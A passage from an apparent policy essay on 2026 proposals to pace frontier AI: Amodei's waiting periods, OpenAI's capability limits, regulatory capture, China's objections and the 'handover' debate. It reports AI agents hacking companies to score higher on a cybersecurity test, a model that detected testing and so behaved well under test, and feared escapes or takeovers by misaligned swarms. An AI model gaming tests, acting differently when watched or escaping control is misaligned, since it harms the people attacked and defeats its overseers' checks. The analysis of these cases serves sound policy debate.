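A commenter on the forum version made a related complaint, that the surgery comparison leaves the decision to a utilitarian planner instead of the patient. Bostrom replied that the patient would presumably have the final say, and that studying the trade-offs can still inform the patient's choice. He argued that one can likewise work out how different choices about AI would affect people's interests without settling who ought to choose. He also expects the real decision to come from a process that is far from perfectly legitimate, so he thinks it more useful to ask how people might influence it for the better.

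He is right that the two questions are separate. But heart patients each decide about their own operation, whereas a launch would impose one decision on people whose interests conflict. A formula for average life expectancy can't settle who has the right to decide for the others. Suppose again that the risk falls by 10% a year and that only years of life count. Someone so old or ill that they have a 10% chance of dying each year should want to launch once the risk is below about 48%. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that the model assumes for everyone after a successful launch, so that person could wait many years and lose almost nothing.

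## The 2026 proposals by AI companies to slow down

The late pause that Bostrom favours depends on a leading developer giving up some of its lead. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic temporarily held back some of their training, and their chief executives called for the whole industry to slow down. Each company still decided for itself when to stop and start again.

### From the July attack to the September essay

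The attack on Hugging Face was the turning point. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's agents hacked at least two companies to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training, and that companies might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt.

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development, because competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Their request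 is close to what Carlsmith, who signed the statement, calls building the brakes.

*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, relays a rough count that 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google had signed the letter. The letter is good evidence that many senior people are worried, but these shares are too small to show that most of their colleagues agree.

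OpenAI also stopped its biggest training run for a few weeks that summer to tighten security and run more safety tests on its new model, Astra. Rodriguez (2026) explains in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, so its good behaviour in tests was weak evidence that it was safe. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Rodriguez blames competition. In 2025 OpenAI had written into its safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections.

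In September Amodei called for an immediate slowdown for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently. Studying their alignment, he wrote, was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from current models, and he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is similar to Bostrom's argument for pausing late. The view also suits his interests, since his company grew enormously after 2023.

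Amodei's plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, as banks sometimes do with their supervisors. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from governments where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

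Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported the proposal, but that Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". Later in September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models after another incident with its agents. The voluntary accord that Trump and six executives signed that month recommended measures similar to embedded evaluators, but it did not require anyone to slow down.

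### Five principles for a law

On 30 November, the day OpenAI proposed limits on how smart AI becomes relative to people, Amodei set out five principles for legislation. Lifland responded the next day for the AI Futures Project:

| Principle | What it would require | Lifland's response |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess each new frontier model when they begin training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents | Supports it |
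| Testing and auditing | Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models, and the government can block dangerous ones | Supports it, but expects disputes over what counts as dangerous |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders inside each company check its safety practices | Supports it |
| A speed limit | Companies wait before using a new model to improve later ones | Supports it, but wants a longer wait |
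| Pacing the frontier | Companies meet safety thresholds before making more capable models | Would rather cap the computing power used for AI research |

Amodei also wanted states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026) agreed on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

Anthropic took some steps of its own. It postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, and Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that it will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The delay let Anthropic move staff to security work, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 issues in its internal systems. Anthropic also paused the general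 release of new frontier models and began an experiment with a 14-day waiting period, shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require.

### How a waiting period slows things down

Normally a company can immediately use a new model to write code and run experiments for the next one. Under Amodei's proposed rule, if a new frontier model was significantly more capable than earlier ones, the company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to make future models more capable. People could study the model in the meantime, and a government agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

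A 75-day wait would not delay the next model by 75 days, because the company would keep working with its old one. Suppose that the old model lets researchers work at twice their unaided speed and the new one at three times. During the wait they do 150 days' worth of unaided work instead of 225. Once they can use the new model, they make up the missing 75 days' worth in 25 days. In general, a wait of *w* days delays the next model by

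*w* × (1 − *s*₀ / *s*₁)

days, where *s*₀ is the speed of research with the old model and *s*₁ the speed with the new one. If the new model were ten times as fast as the old one, a 75-day wait would cause a delay of 67.5 days. The rule would therefore slow an explosion in capabilities more than it would slow steady progress.

In Lifland's fuller model, starting the 60 to 90 day wait in January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively, if it stayed in force throughout the period of rapid progress. The six-week delay in pretraining pushes dangerous capabilities back by only two or three days. Anthropic continued its other research during those weeks, so by January it may have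 better methods to use in the postponed run.

These estimates are very uncertain, and each is the median of a wide range of results. The figures for the longer wait assume that it applies to every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. If the law covered only models with "significantly greater" capabilities, a company might avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps. However, Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay. AI research has not yet been fully automated, so there is no past case to test the model against.

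Even if the figures are only roughly right, the waiting period would gain about two months before AI could do all AI research by itself, far less than the year or two Amodei hoped for. The rest would have to come from a much longer wait, from his fifth principle, or from an agreement with other countries.

A short delay can still be worthwhile. If Carlsmith's threshold is scaled down from a year to two months, the delay has to cut the risk from misalignment by only about 0.02 to 0.17 percentage points. Two extra months with a new model might well do that. Anthropic's six-week delay may also have been worthwhile for the security work alone, since the length of a delay doesn't measure how hard a model is to steal.

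There is also some independent evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, investigated Anthropic from the inside and found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). It attributed most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to research. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, an analysis that would help outsiders judge whether the acceleration is likely to continue. If the acceleration continues, safety researchers will have about half as long as before to understand each advance.

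### Why Amodei rejects a pause

Amodei argues for continuing to train because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that they could not.

The first reason is strongest against a long pause by the United States alone. It is much weaker against a short pause, since ChinaTalk concludes that the United States may not need an agreement with China to slow down. It is also weak against a slowdown that China joins, such as Lifland's Plan A.

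Bostrom's model shows that the benefits of AI are a reason to keep any pause short. But a halt to training would not take away the AI people already have. Rodriguez thinks today's models could still transform science and medicine, and that nobody is close to using them to their full potential.

The third reason is the most important, because a pause would gain little if companies could learn to build superintelligence safely while they carry on. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland thinks this would take many years of slowdown, and doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. If he is right, even all of Amodei's extra time would not be enough. The slowdown would also have to last far longer than the American lead, so Lifland expects that China would have to agree to it.

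Mowshowitz thinks Amodei has faith that companies can reduce the risk to an acceptable level by doing their jobs well and being moderately cautious. He accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but complains that Amodei asserts that things will turn out well and hardly argues for it. In November, Mowshowitz wrote in *Quickly, There's No Time* that he had not seen any plan likely to make superintelligence go well if somebody built it in 2027.

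Mowshowitz also criticises Anthropic's strategy of a "race to the top", in which it competes at the frontier and shows other companies that careful practices are good for business. Amodei gives the example of recruits who tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, after which those companies take more interest in it. Staying ahead gives Anthropic more influence, but Amodei admits that it also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz thinks the influence doesn't justify the acceleration, because he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate.

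Amodei's promise to stop also reverses the burden of proof in Ord's moratorium, because development continues until Anthropic loses confidence.

### Disagreements over what to slow

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that regulators cannot safely judge models one at a time, because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become. Common Dreams quotes their warning of "safety-washing or regulatory capture", in which companies carry on dangerously with official approval. The testing of Astra supports their argument, since the testers could not tell whether it was safe. A cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research would be easier to apply, because inspectors could measure how much they use. But a cap would restrict safe and dangerous research alike unless somebody decided which work to exempt, which would bring back some of the same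 disputes.

Lifland nevertheless supports giving the government the power to block models. He expects this to work badly in many ways but thinks it is better than trusting companies to weigh the public's interests against their own.

Others want to restrict much less. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) proposes that companies develop models as fast as they like but test them thoroughly before release, as drug companies do with medicines. This would help with some kinds of misuse, but it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not released the model that carried it out. Unlike a drug in a laboratory, a model in a company's data centre may be able to get out by itself.

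*Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, by Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, takes a middle position. Fist and Khan read the employees' letter as making three claims: that companies are close to automating AI research, that this would be very risky, and that an option to slow it down is a good response. They think these claims have enough merit to justify preparing, but they are not certain that pacing would do more good than harm. If automated research passed a danger threshold, they would encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest research into making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, says any new rules should avoid concentrating power in a few companies.

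### Whether the rules would favour the companies that proposed them

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, accuses Amodei of inviting regulatory capture, in which an industry gets regulators to serve its interests instead of the public's. In remarks that Freedom Bunker summarises, he argues that rules aimed at companies with large legal teams let those companies write the rules and shut everyone else out. He also complains that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off.

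Part of this charge is plausible. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that Anthropic can afford testing and evaluators far more easily than a smaller company trying to reach the frontier. But the law would cover only companies at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would be exempt. The waiting period might even help challengers, because it would hold back the leader's best model while they caught up. The rules most likely to protect Anthropic are therefore the ones with large fixed costs, and a government could reduce that advantage by paying for the tests.

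Tech Trenches is also suspicious of the timing. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, and Amodei published his essay eleven days later. The company had already told investors in October that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month. This makes the delay more likely to be real, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but it also means that part of the announcement was already known. The shares rose on the day of the essay, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay. Tech Trenches admits that it cannot prove anyone deliberately timed the essay.

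Its objection about verification is stronger. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining, and Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment work is good enough for pretraining to start. It also decides which research counts as safety work and so is exempt from the 14-day wait. Embedded evaluators could check both decisions, but only if Anthropic let them see the records and publish what they found.

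The best evidence for the capture charge is a leaked draft bill that Anthropic promoted in Congress in October. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could have asked a court to halt a model, and it would have had to show an imminent risk of more than a billion dollars in damage or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The draft would also have overridden state rules on disclosing risks, outside evaluation and reporting incidents. Six weeks later, Amodei argued for nearly the opposite. By then, an Anthropic policy lead had said the company would change the language on state laws.

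In a post on X that Common Dreams reproduced, Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, wrote that this was the only federal bill Anthropic had supported. He suggested that someone write the strong bill the essay describes, so everyone can see whether Anthropic backs it. That would test Anthropic's intentions much better than another essay would.

Some critics go further and argue that talk of superintelligence serves the companies that build it. They say that a product that could kill everyone sounds powerful enough to run a business, and that news coverage of extinction leaves less room for coverage of plagiarism or water use. Alexander (2026) replied in October, in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, that experts with no ties to AI companies are just as worried, that the executives were worried long before they had companies to promote, and that such plots would be incredibly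 stupid.

Alexander's main evidence is a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers who had presented papers at major conferences. Most were academics with no company affiliation. More than half put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 10% or more, and about 72% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. Alexander also cites a 2013 discussion, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, in which Amodei debated the danger of superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others. Several researchers have since given up large sums by leaving AI companies to warn the public. One of them, Jacob Coxon, signed the employees' letter in July and resigned from Anthropic in September.

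This is a convincing reply to the claim that companies invented the danger. It is a much weaker reply to the charge of regulatory capture, because an executive can sincerely fear superintelligence and still prefer rules that favor their company. The people who answered the survey may also have been more worried than those who did not, and wanting more safety research is different from wanting a waiting period or a pause.

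### China's objection

Chinese critics think the proposals serve American power. Alberto quotes the state-run newspaper Global Times, which called Amodei's September plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony". He also reports that Beijing dismissed the plan as a "Cold War playbook".

Amodei gives them some grounds for this. He wants to coordinate with China on safety, but also to deny it advanced chips and chip-making equipment and to stop Chinese companies from training on the outputs of American models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* notes his condition that a slowdown not let China overtake the United States and its allies. To Beijing, this looks like a proposal for both countries to slow down while America stays permanently ahead.

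Amodei would reply that an authoritarian state with the most powerful AI is a danger in itself. Many people in democracies would agree, but that argument is a poor basis for asking such a state to cooperate. In the stag hunt described earlier, a country waits only if it is confident that its rival will wait too. Export controls give America time to slow down, but they also give China a reason to doubt that the slowdown is about safety. China would find a pause more believable if it visibly slowed American companies first, as Lifland proposes.

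### What the signatories hope for

Signers of the employees' letter have different views of a good future. In comments Mowshowitz collected, Vie McCoy of OpenAI looks forward to "a thousand beautiful futures" in a galaxy with many superintelligences. McCoy opposes stopping AI and promises to fight any pause with no end. Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, thinks the world may urgently need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

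Their colleague Jason Wolfe cares more about who decides. He wants people to remain in control of AI development and democratic processes to set its speed. Leo Gao thinks humanity has to slow down to survive. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, does not know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary, but thinks it would be negligent to have no plan for one.

These differences count against the charge that everyone who wants restraint shares a narrow value target. The signatories could all agree to the letter because they asked for the ability to slow AI down and left open when to use it, for how long and for what purpose. Nate Soares, who wants a ban, thought the wording far too soft. He compared the signatories to engineers who disagree about whether a bridge has a small or a large chance of collapsing and begin their joint statement by praising its potential to improve commutes.

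If governments built the tools, the signatories would soon have to choose between their visions. McCoy would presumably want a pause to end, while Carroll might still want a ban. It is also unclear which of them has more support, because only 70 of the 1,134 signatories had left a public comment when akrolsmir (2026) copied the list in *Pacing the Frontier* on the day the letter came out.

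## The 2026 dispute over handing decisions to aligned AI

In autumn 2026, people in and around the AI companies began to argue about where a slower and safer path was leading. Critics suspected that many AI builders expected humans to hand the main decisions to superintelligence once it was aligned, and they called this view "handoverism". Their criticism resembles the older accusation that alignment advocates have one movement's utopia in mind, but it is mainly about who would be in charge.

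Whether aligned AI should take over decisions from people affects how a pause should end. Someone who wants a handover would end the pause once researchers trusted a system enough to let it take over, while someone who wants people to stay in charge would also need to know that people could still overrule the system ten years later. If advocates of a slowdown were quietly preparing a handover, they would be asking the public to support a goal they hadn't disclosed.

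A handover could be objectionable even if it made everyone better off. The New York Times columnist Ezra Klein, in *Изкуственият интелект може да ни направи по-богати от всякога* (a Bulgarian translation of his column), asks whether Americans would press a button that made China by far the strongest power on Earth. In return they would become richer than ever, with new medicines and cheap energy, but they could never take their power back. He then replaces China with AI. Anyone who would refuse to press the button because they want to govern themselves has a similar reason to refuse to hand power to AI.

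### Losing control without deciding to

Dean Ball of OpenAI calls the expectation of a handover the "silent consensus". He described it in a lecture at Harvard in October and adapted the lecture as *The Silent Consensus*, an essay on OpenAI's website that he says gives only his own views. In his account, people could lose their place gradually:

1. A company's AI systems become able to do almost all its work, including research, negotiation and investment.
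2. They do it better than people, even people with AI to help them, so human involvement only slows the company down.
3. The owners take their hands off the wheel to keep up with competitors, and other companies do the same.
4. The market comes to serve the demands of machines as much as the wants of people, or more.

Ball does not claim to know what would happen next. The machines might look after people very well, a few people might hold extraordinary power, or everyone might become equally powerless. In each case humans would no longer run the world.

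None of these steps requires a misaligned AI, because every system could be doing what its owner asked. Suppose human review adds 5% to a company's costs, in a market where companies keep 4% of their revenue as profit. A company that keeps its reviewers will lose money unless its rivals have to keep theirs. A law requiring every company to have reviewers could solve that problem without limiting training. But the law would achieve little if the reviewers could not tell a good decision from a bad one.

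Not everyone who expects a handover wants one. Ball told Axios that the idea is extremely common in AI safety circles, but added, "People don't always think it's good. Some people do." Some people openly discuss what a good handover would involve. A forum post, *three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, describes what people might do during one. AIs would consult trusted humans on subjects the AIs had not yet mastered, such as philosophy, and would show people proposed futures to learn what those people value. The post compares the humans to assistants and the AIs to their users.

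Other remarks are weaker evidence. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who left Anthropic to warn about extinction, told the television host Jon Stewart that he believes in the industry's utopia, which he described as a world with no jobs and a high income for everyone. Klein says he has often heard versions of this from people at AI companies. But people without jobs could still vote, make laws and switch machines off, so someone can hope for that world without wanting AI to govern it.

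### The Axios report and Amodei's reply

On 25 November Axios reported that top AI executives were pushing back against the view that humanity should cede some decisions to superintelligent systems. Axios's sources called this view common inside Anthropic. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* notes that the critics had not named the company. Mowshowitz thinks the criticism attributed to "top AI executives" is largely a line that often comes from OpenAI. He also finds the framing uncharitable, since everyone who uses an AI agent leaves some decisions to it. The report appeared six days after Anthropic listed its shares, when rivals had an obvious interest in making the company look sinister.

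Amodei replied the same day, calling it a terrible idea to turn government over to AI. Defenders of autocracy have long claimed that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. Amodei doubts this, but argues that even if the claim is true, people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He says this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI". He would let AI help citizens find common ground, but leave political decisions to them.

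This argument is strong because it holds even if the AI is perfectly aligned and governs well. It also has implications Amodei does not draw. A training ban that two governments imposed on the whole world would put security ahead of other people's self-determination. A company that built superintelligence without asking the public would be open to the same complaint.

The comparison with autocracy is weaker if voters choose a handover. Democracies already let central banks set interest rates, and few people call this tyranny. But a later parliament can take that power back, whereas nobody could take it back from a system too capable to overrule, so one generation's vote would bind all later generations. Amodei's argument is most convincing against a permanent handover, and it leaves room for delegation that people can reverse.

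Amodei also distinguishes governing people from carrying out tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He thinks automating tasks will save many lives, but he may want limits where AI builds its own successors, and he would slow some uses to give workers time to adapt. He says there are no easy answers, and that society, governments, companies and consumers should each make some of these choices.

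The handover Ball describes, however, consists almost entirely of tasks. If AI assessed every application to a ministry, drafted every regulation and wrote all the minister's briefings, the minister might do little except sign, even though nobody had turned government over to AI. Amodei's reply clearly rejects rule by AI but does not explain what would prevent it from developing gradually in this way.

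He had told The New York Times in February that people really want to turn things over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. In late 2024 he predicted that AI systems would be "the leaders" and would order humans or other AI systems around. Neither remark contradicts his denial, since the first concerns particular tasks and the second is a forecast. But the forecast suggests that he expected something close to what Ball describes, and his reply did not address it.

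Anthropic's official statements give the charge little direct support. A spokesperson told Axios that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Anthropic said in early November that it did not expect Claude to be able to build successive frontier models safely without meaningful human supervision or understanding. Mowshowitz, often a harsh critic of the company, found that Amodei's denial matched his other public statements. The closest he found to contrary evidence was a slide from a 2023 presentation about Anthropic's safety policy, and he doubts the slide went through full corporate approval. Mowshowitz says that Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, has also disavowed the silent consensus.

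But in its filing for the share sale, Anthropic said each version of Claude directly accelerates the next, and Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its code in September. This shows that the company is delegating a lot of work to Claude, but not that it wants Claude to rule.

Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave in a document it calls Claude's constitution. Joshua Achiam, who has worked at OpenAI, argues in a comment that appears in Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* that many agreeable-looking choices in the document could give Claude great authority, perhaps even a mandate, to decide whom to grant power to. This is a reasonable worry about vague ethical language, but it is one reader's inference, from someone with ties to a competitor, and it does not show that Anthropic intends the result.

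There is good evidence that some people expect a handover and that some would welcome one, but no comparable evidence that any company wants a slowdown to bring one about.

### Rejecting a handover without a plan to prevent it

Mowshowitz accuses most AI companies of knowing that handing decisions to AI is unpopular but having nothing better to offer. He thinks they talk vaguely about democracy and hope that people, with help from wiser AIs, will work something out.

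Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". He was writing after an Anthropic mathematician claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help, though nobody had verified the proof. Wang urged the industry to question whether superintelligence is inevitable and to leave its default path. Common Dreams reports that Will Fithian replied that Wang never said Meta would slow down, or that the government should make it slow down.

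Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who has worked on alignment at OpenAI, has a more specific idea. As Mowshowitz summarises it, people would use AI to monitor and control other AI, and would keep aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones so that no misaligned system became capable enough to endanger the world. Barak thinks people will quickly lose control on the present path. Mowshowitz objects that the plan needs a cap on the rate of progress and that Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce one.

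### OpenAI's proposed limits

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed a different kind of cap. In mid-November they said they strongly disagreed with a gradual handover. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Altman said that preventing one would require accounting for competitive pressure and for both accidental and deliberate transfers of control. On 30 November they published a statement with two principles. The first is that there should be limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, which could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second is that a developer should have to show it has sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

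They want limits even on perfectly aligned AI, since people may be unable to control what they cannot understand. A system could do what people want and still escape their control. Suppose a finance minister asks an aligned AI for a budget that will reduce poverty, and gets a plan that no human economist can follow. She can still reject it, but she no longer has the knowledge to judge it, and she has learned that rejecting such plans usually makes people poorer, so she signs. If she had described her goal badly, or the AI had made a mistake, she would probably not find out in time.

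OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, which it calls its closest approximation of a model's IQ. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ to the *n* words that actually come next, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

If a model assigns three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. The model's average uncertainty per word is the same as for a choice among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better.

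Calculating perplexity takes little compute, and the result is hard to dispute if every company tests its models on the same unseen text. But it is an incomplete measure of what an AI can do. Training a model to carry out tasks, giving it longer to think or running hundreds of copies together can all make it more capable without lowering its perplexity. Perplexity also offers no obvious comparison with people, because language models could predict the next word better than humans years before anyone called them superintelligent. OpenAI would use other evaluations too, and would probably have to rely on them heavily.

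OpenAI wants the test at the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor the model. Researchers now read the reasoning a model writes out as it solves a problem. Brockman warned that this method may become less effective as models do more of their computation without writing it down.

The limits are also a change of position for Altman and Brockman. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), they and Sutskever argued that trying to stop superintelligence would be risky and difficult, because it would require something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might not work. Altman and Brockman now say they would rather never build it than surrender human control. But a worldwide limit would need much the same enforcement as a ban, and they do not say who would provide it. OpenAI also has a competitive interest in a limit, because it would most restrict the leading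 company, which many people thought was Anthropic, according to Axios.

A limit on AI set relative to human intelligence also depends on how much people enhance themselves. According to The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, Altman wrote in 2017 that humanity's best hope was to merge with machines. If enhanced humans counted when setting the limit, it could rise quickly, and people who refused enhancement might be unable to understand either the AIs or their enhanced neighbours. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman said that society would soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become.

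### Whether alignment is enough

OpenAI's statement departs from the alignment-first view, because it implies that aligning superintelligence may not be enough. Let *a* be the chance that researchers align superintelligence, and *c* the chance that people keep control of it if they do. Leaving aside cases in which people control a misaligned superintelligence, the chance that they stay in charge is

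*a* × *c*.

If *a* is 90% and *c* is 50%, their product is 45%. Perfect alignment would raise it only to 50%, while raising *c* to 90% would raise it to 81%. Someone who judges the future only by how well people live might not mind a low *c*, because an aligned system would treat them well. But people who value self-government would see a future that people do not run as a loss, even if it were comfortable.

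Defenders of the alignment-first view can reply that if people want to stay in charge, an AI that leaves them helpless is not really aligned. That is a fair point about the word. An AI with this aim might refuse to take over, and might explain its plans in terms that people could follow. But good behaviour by each AI would not remove the pressure on companies to stop involving people. Alignment and a limit on capability deal with different dangers:

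| Danger | Would alignment prevent it? | Would a limit on capability prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| An AI pursues goals that nobody chose | Yes | Partly, because people can stop a weaker AI more easily |
| A few people use obedient AI to rule everyone else | No, if the AI serves only them | Partly, because they would still need help from other people |
| Competition pushes people out of decisions | Not by itself | Yes, while human involvement still improves the results |
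| People approve plans they cannot understand | Only if the AI can make them understandable | Yes, if the limit is low enough |

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, warns in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* that companies that succeeded in aligning superintelligence would create the most intense concentration of power in history. Stephen Casper, an incoming professor of public policy at Harvard, told Shapira in *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE* that he supports a pause but also wants to halt research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals. He is relatively unworried about extinction and more concerned that a handful of companies will enfeeble the public. His position shows that someone can support restraint while rejecting the alignment-first view.

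AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* also concludes that alignment alone is not enough, but it is more hopeful. It argues that known methods of controlling AI agents would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and that control can keep pace with capabilities if companies invest in better methods and use them. This argument is persuasive for systems like those of 2026, but less reassuring for an AI whose plans its overseers cannot follow, which is the case that concerns Altman and Brockman.

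Mowshowitz thinks every alternative to a handover is at least as bad, except not building superintelligence at all. He reaches this by elimination, because every other proposal he knows of either involves something worse or would soon fall apart. This doesn't prove that no better plan exists, but anyone who has one would need to show that it avoids both problems. OpenAI's limits are an attempt to do so, but they would be unstable in the way he describes without enforcement, which a ban would also need.

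Ball's remedies show how this could create a new problem. Exame's *'É hora de encerrar a corrida da IA', diz executivo da OpenAI* (2026) reports that in September he called for an end to the AI race because experts could not, or soon would not be able to, guarantee the safety of frontier systems. In his Harvard lecture he defended what he called "human chauvinism", the view that the world should remain a human conversation even if AIs join it. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, a critical account in a student magazine, says he was prepared to restrict knowledge of AI to a trusted few and perhaps to nationalise the industry. The magazine infers that a few companies, presumably including OpenAI, would gain a monopoly at public expense. That inference goes beyond the remarks it reports, but restricting knowledge to a trusted few could leave most people with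 little more say over the future than handing decisions to AI would.

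## Public consent: the Statement on Superintelligence and a citizens' assembly

Anyone who wants humans to stay in charge of AI has to decide which humans should be. Most proposals for restraint leave the decision to company executives, a legislature or a few governments, but two others would involve the general public. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban that would stay in force until the public accepted lifting it. In September 2026 the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, proposed that a global citizens' assembly should set the pace of frontier AI.

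Two philosophers have ideas that help in judging these plans. Seth Lazar separates what power is for, how its holders use it, and who holds it. The doctor who locked the apartment block had a good purpose but was the wrong person to act on it. Iason Gabriel, who works at Google DeepMind, argued in 2020 that aligning AI does not require anyone to find the true moral theory. Since people reasonably disagree about morality, he would look for principles that they could all regard as fair. He discussed several ways to find them:

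- People with different moral views may already support the same principle, such as respect for human rights.
- They could ask what they would choose if they did not know their own place in the world.
- They could combine their actual opinions by voting or some other fair procedure.

Gabriel wrote about which values to give an AI, but the same methods can help people decide whether to build one. The Statement relies mainly on the first method and the assembly on the third.

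### One sentence with two conditions

The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would stay in force until scientists broadly agreed that developers would build it safely and keep it under control, and until there was also "strong public buy-in". A note above the sentence describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

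The first signatories included Prince Harry and Meghan, Geoffrey Hinton and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* also lists five Nobel laureates, the two most cited scientists of all time and several religious leaders, and calls the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. This is good evidence against the charge that only one movement's vision of utopia could motivate a ban, because Bannon and the religious leaders probably don't share that movement's hope for trillions of digital minds.

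The Statement on Superintelligence is much weaker evidence of public consent. The institute now counts 71,390 signatures, or about one for every 112,000 people on Earth, and 5,000 of them came from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The celebrities and scientists who signed also have no authority to bind anyone else.

The signatories agreed to less than a pause. The institute's 2023 letter was about training runs, whereas the Statement is about a kind of system that does not exist yet, so someone could sign it and still want companies to train the next few models. But nobody knows in advance which training run will produce superintelligence, so a government enforcing the ban would have to restrict systems well short of it. Those restrictions would probably resemble the Sanders–Casar bill or MIRI's treaty, and many signatories might not support either.

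The condition of scientific consensus is far from met. Many of the AI researchers who answered the 2024 survey put the risk of extinction or a similar disaster at 10% or more. It is also unclear how broad the consensus has to be. If it required 90% of researchers to agree, slightly more than a tenth of them could keep the ban in place indefinitely. Researchers would also have to agree about a system that nobody had built, using only theory and experience with weaker systems.

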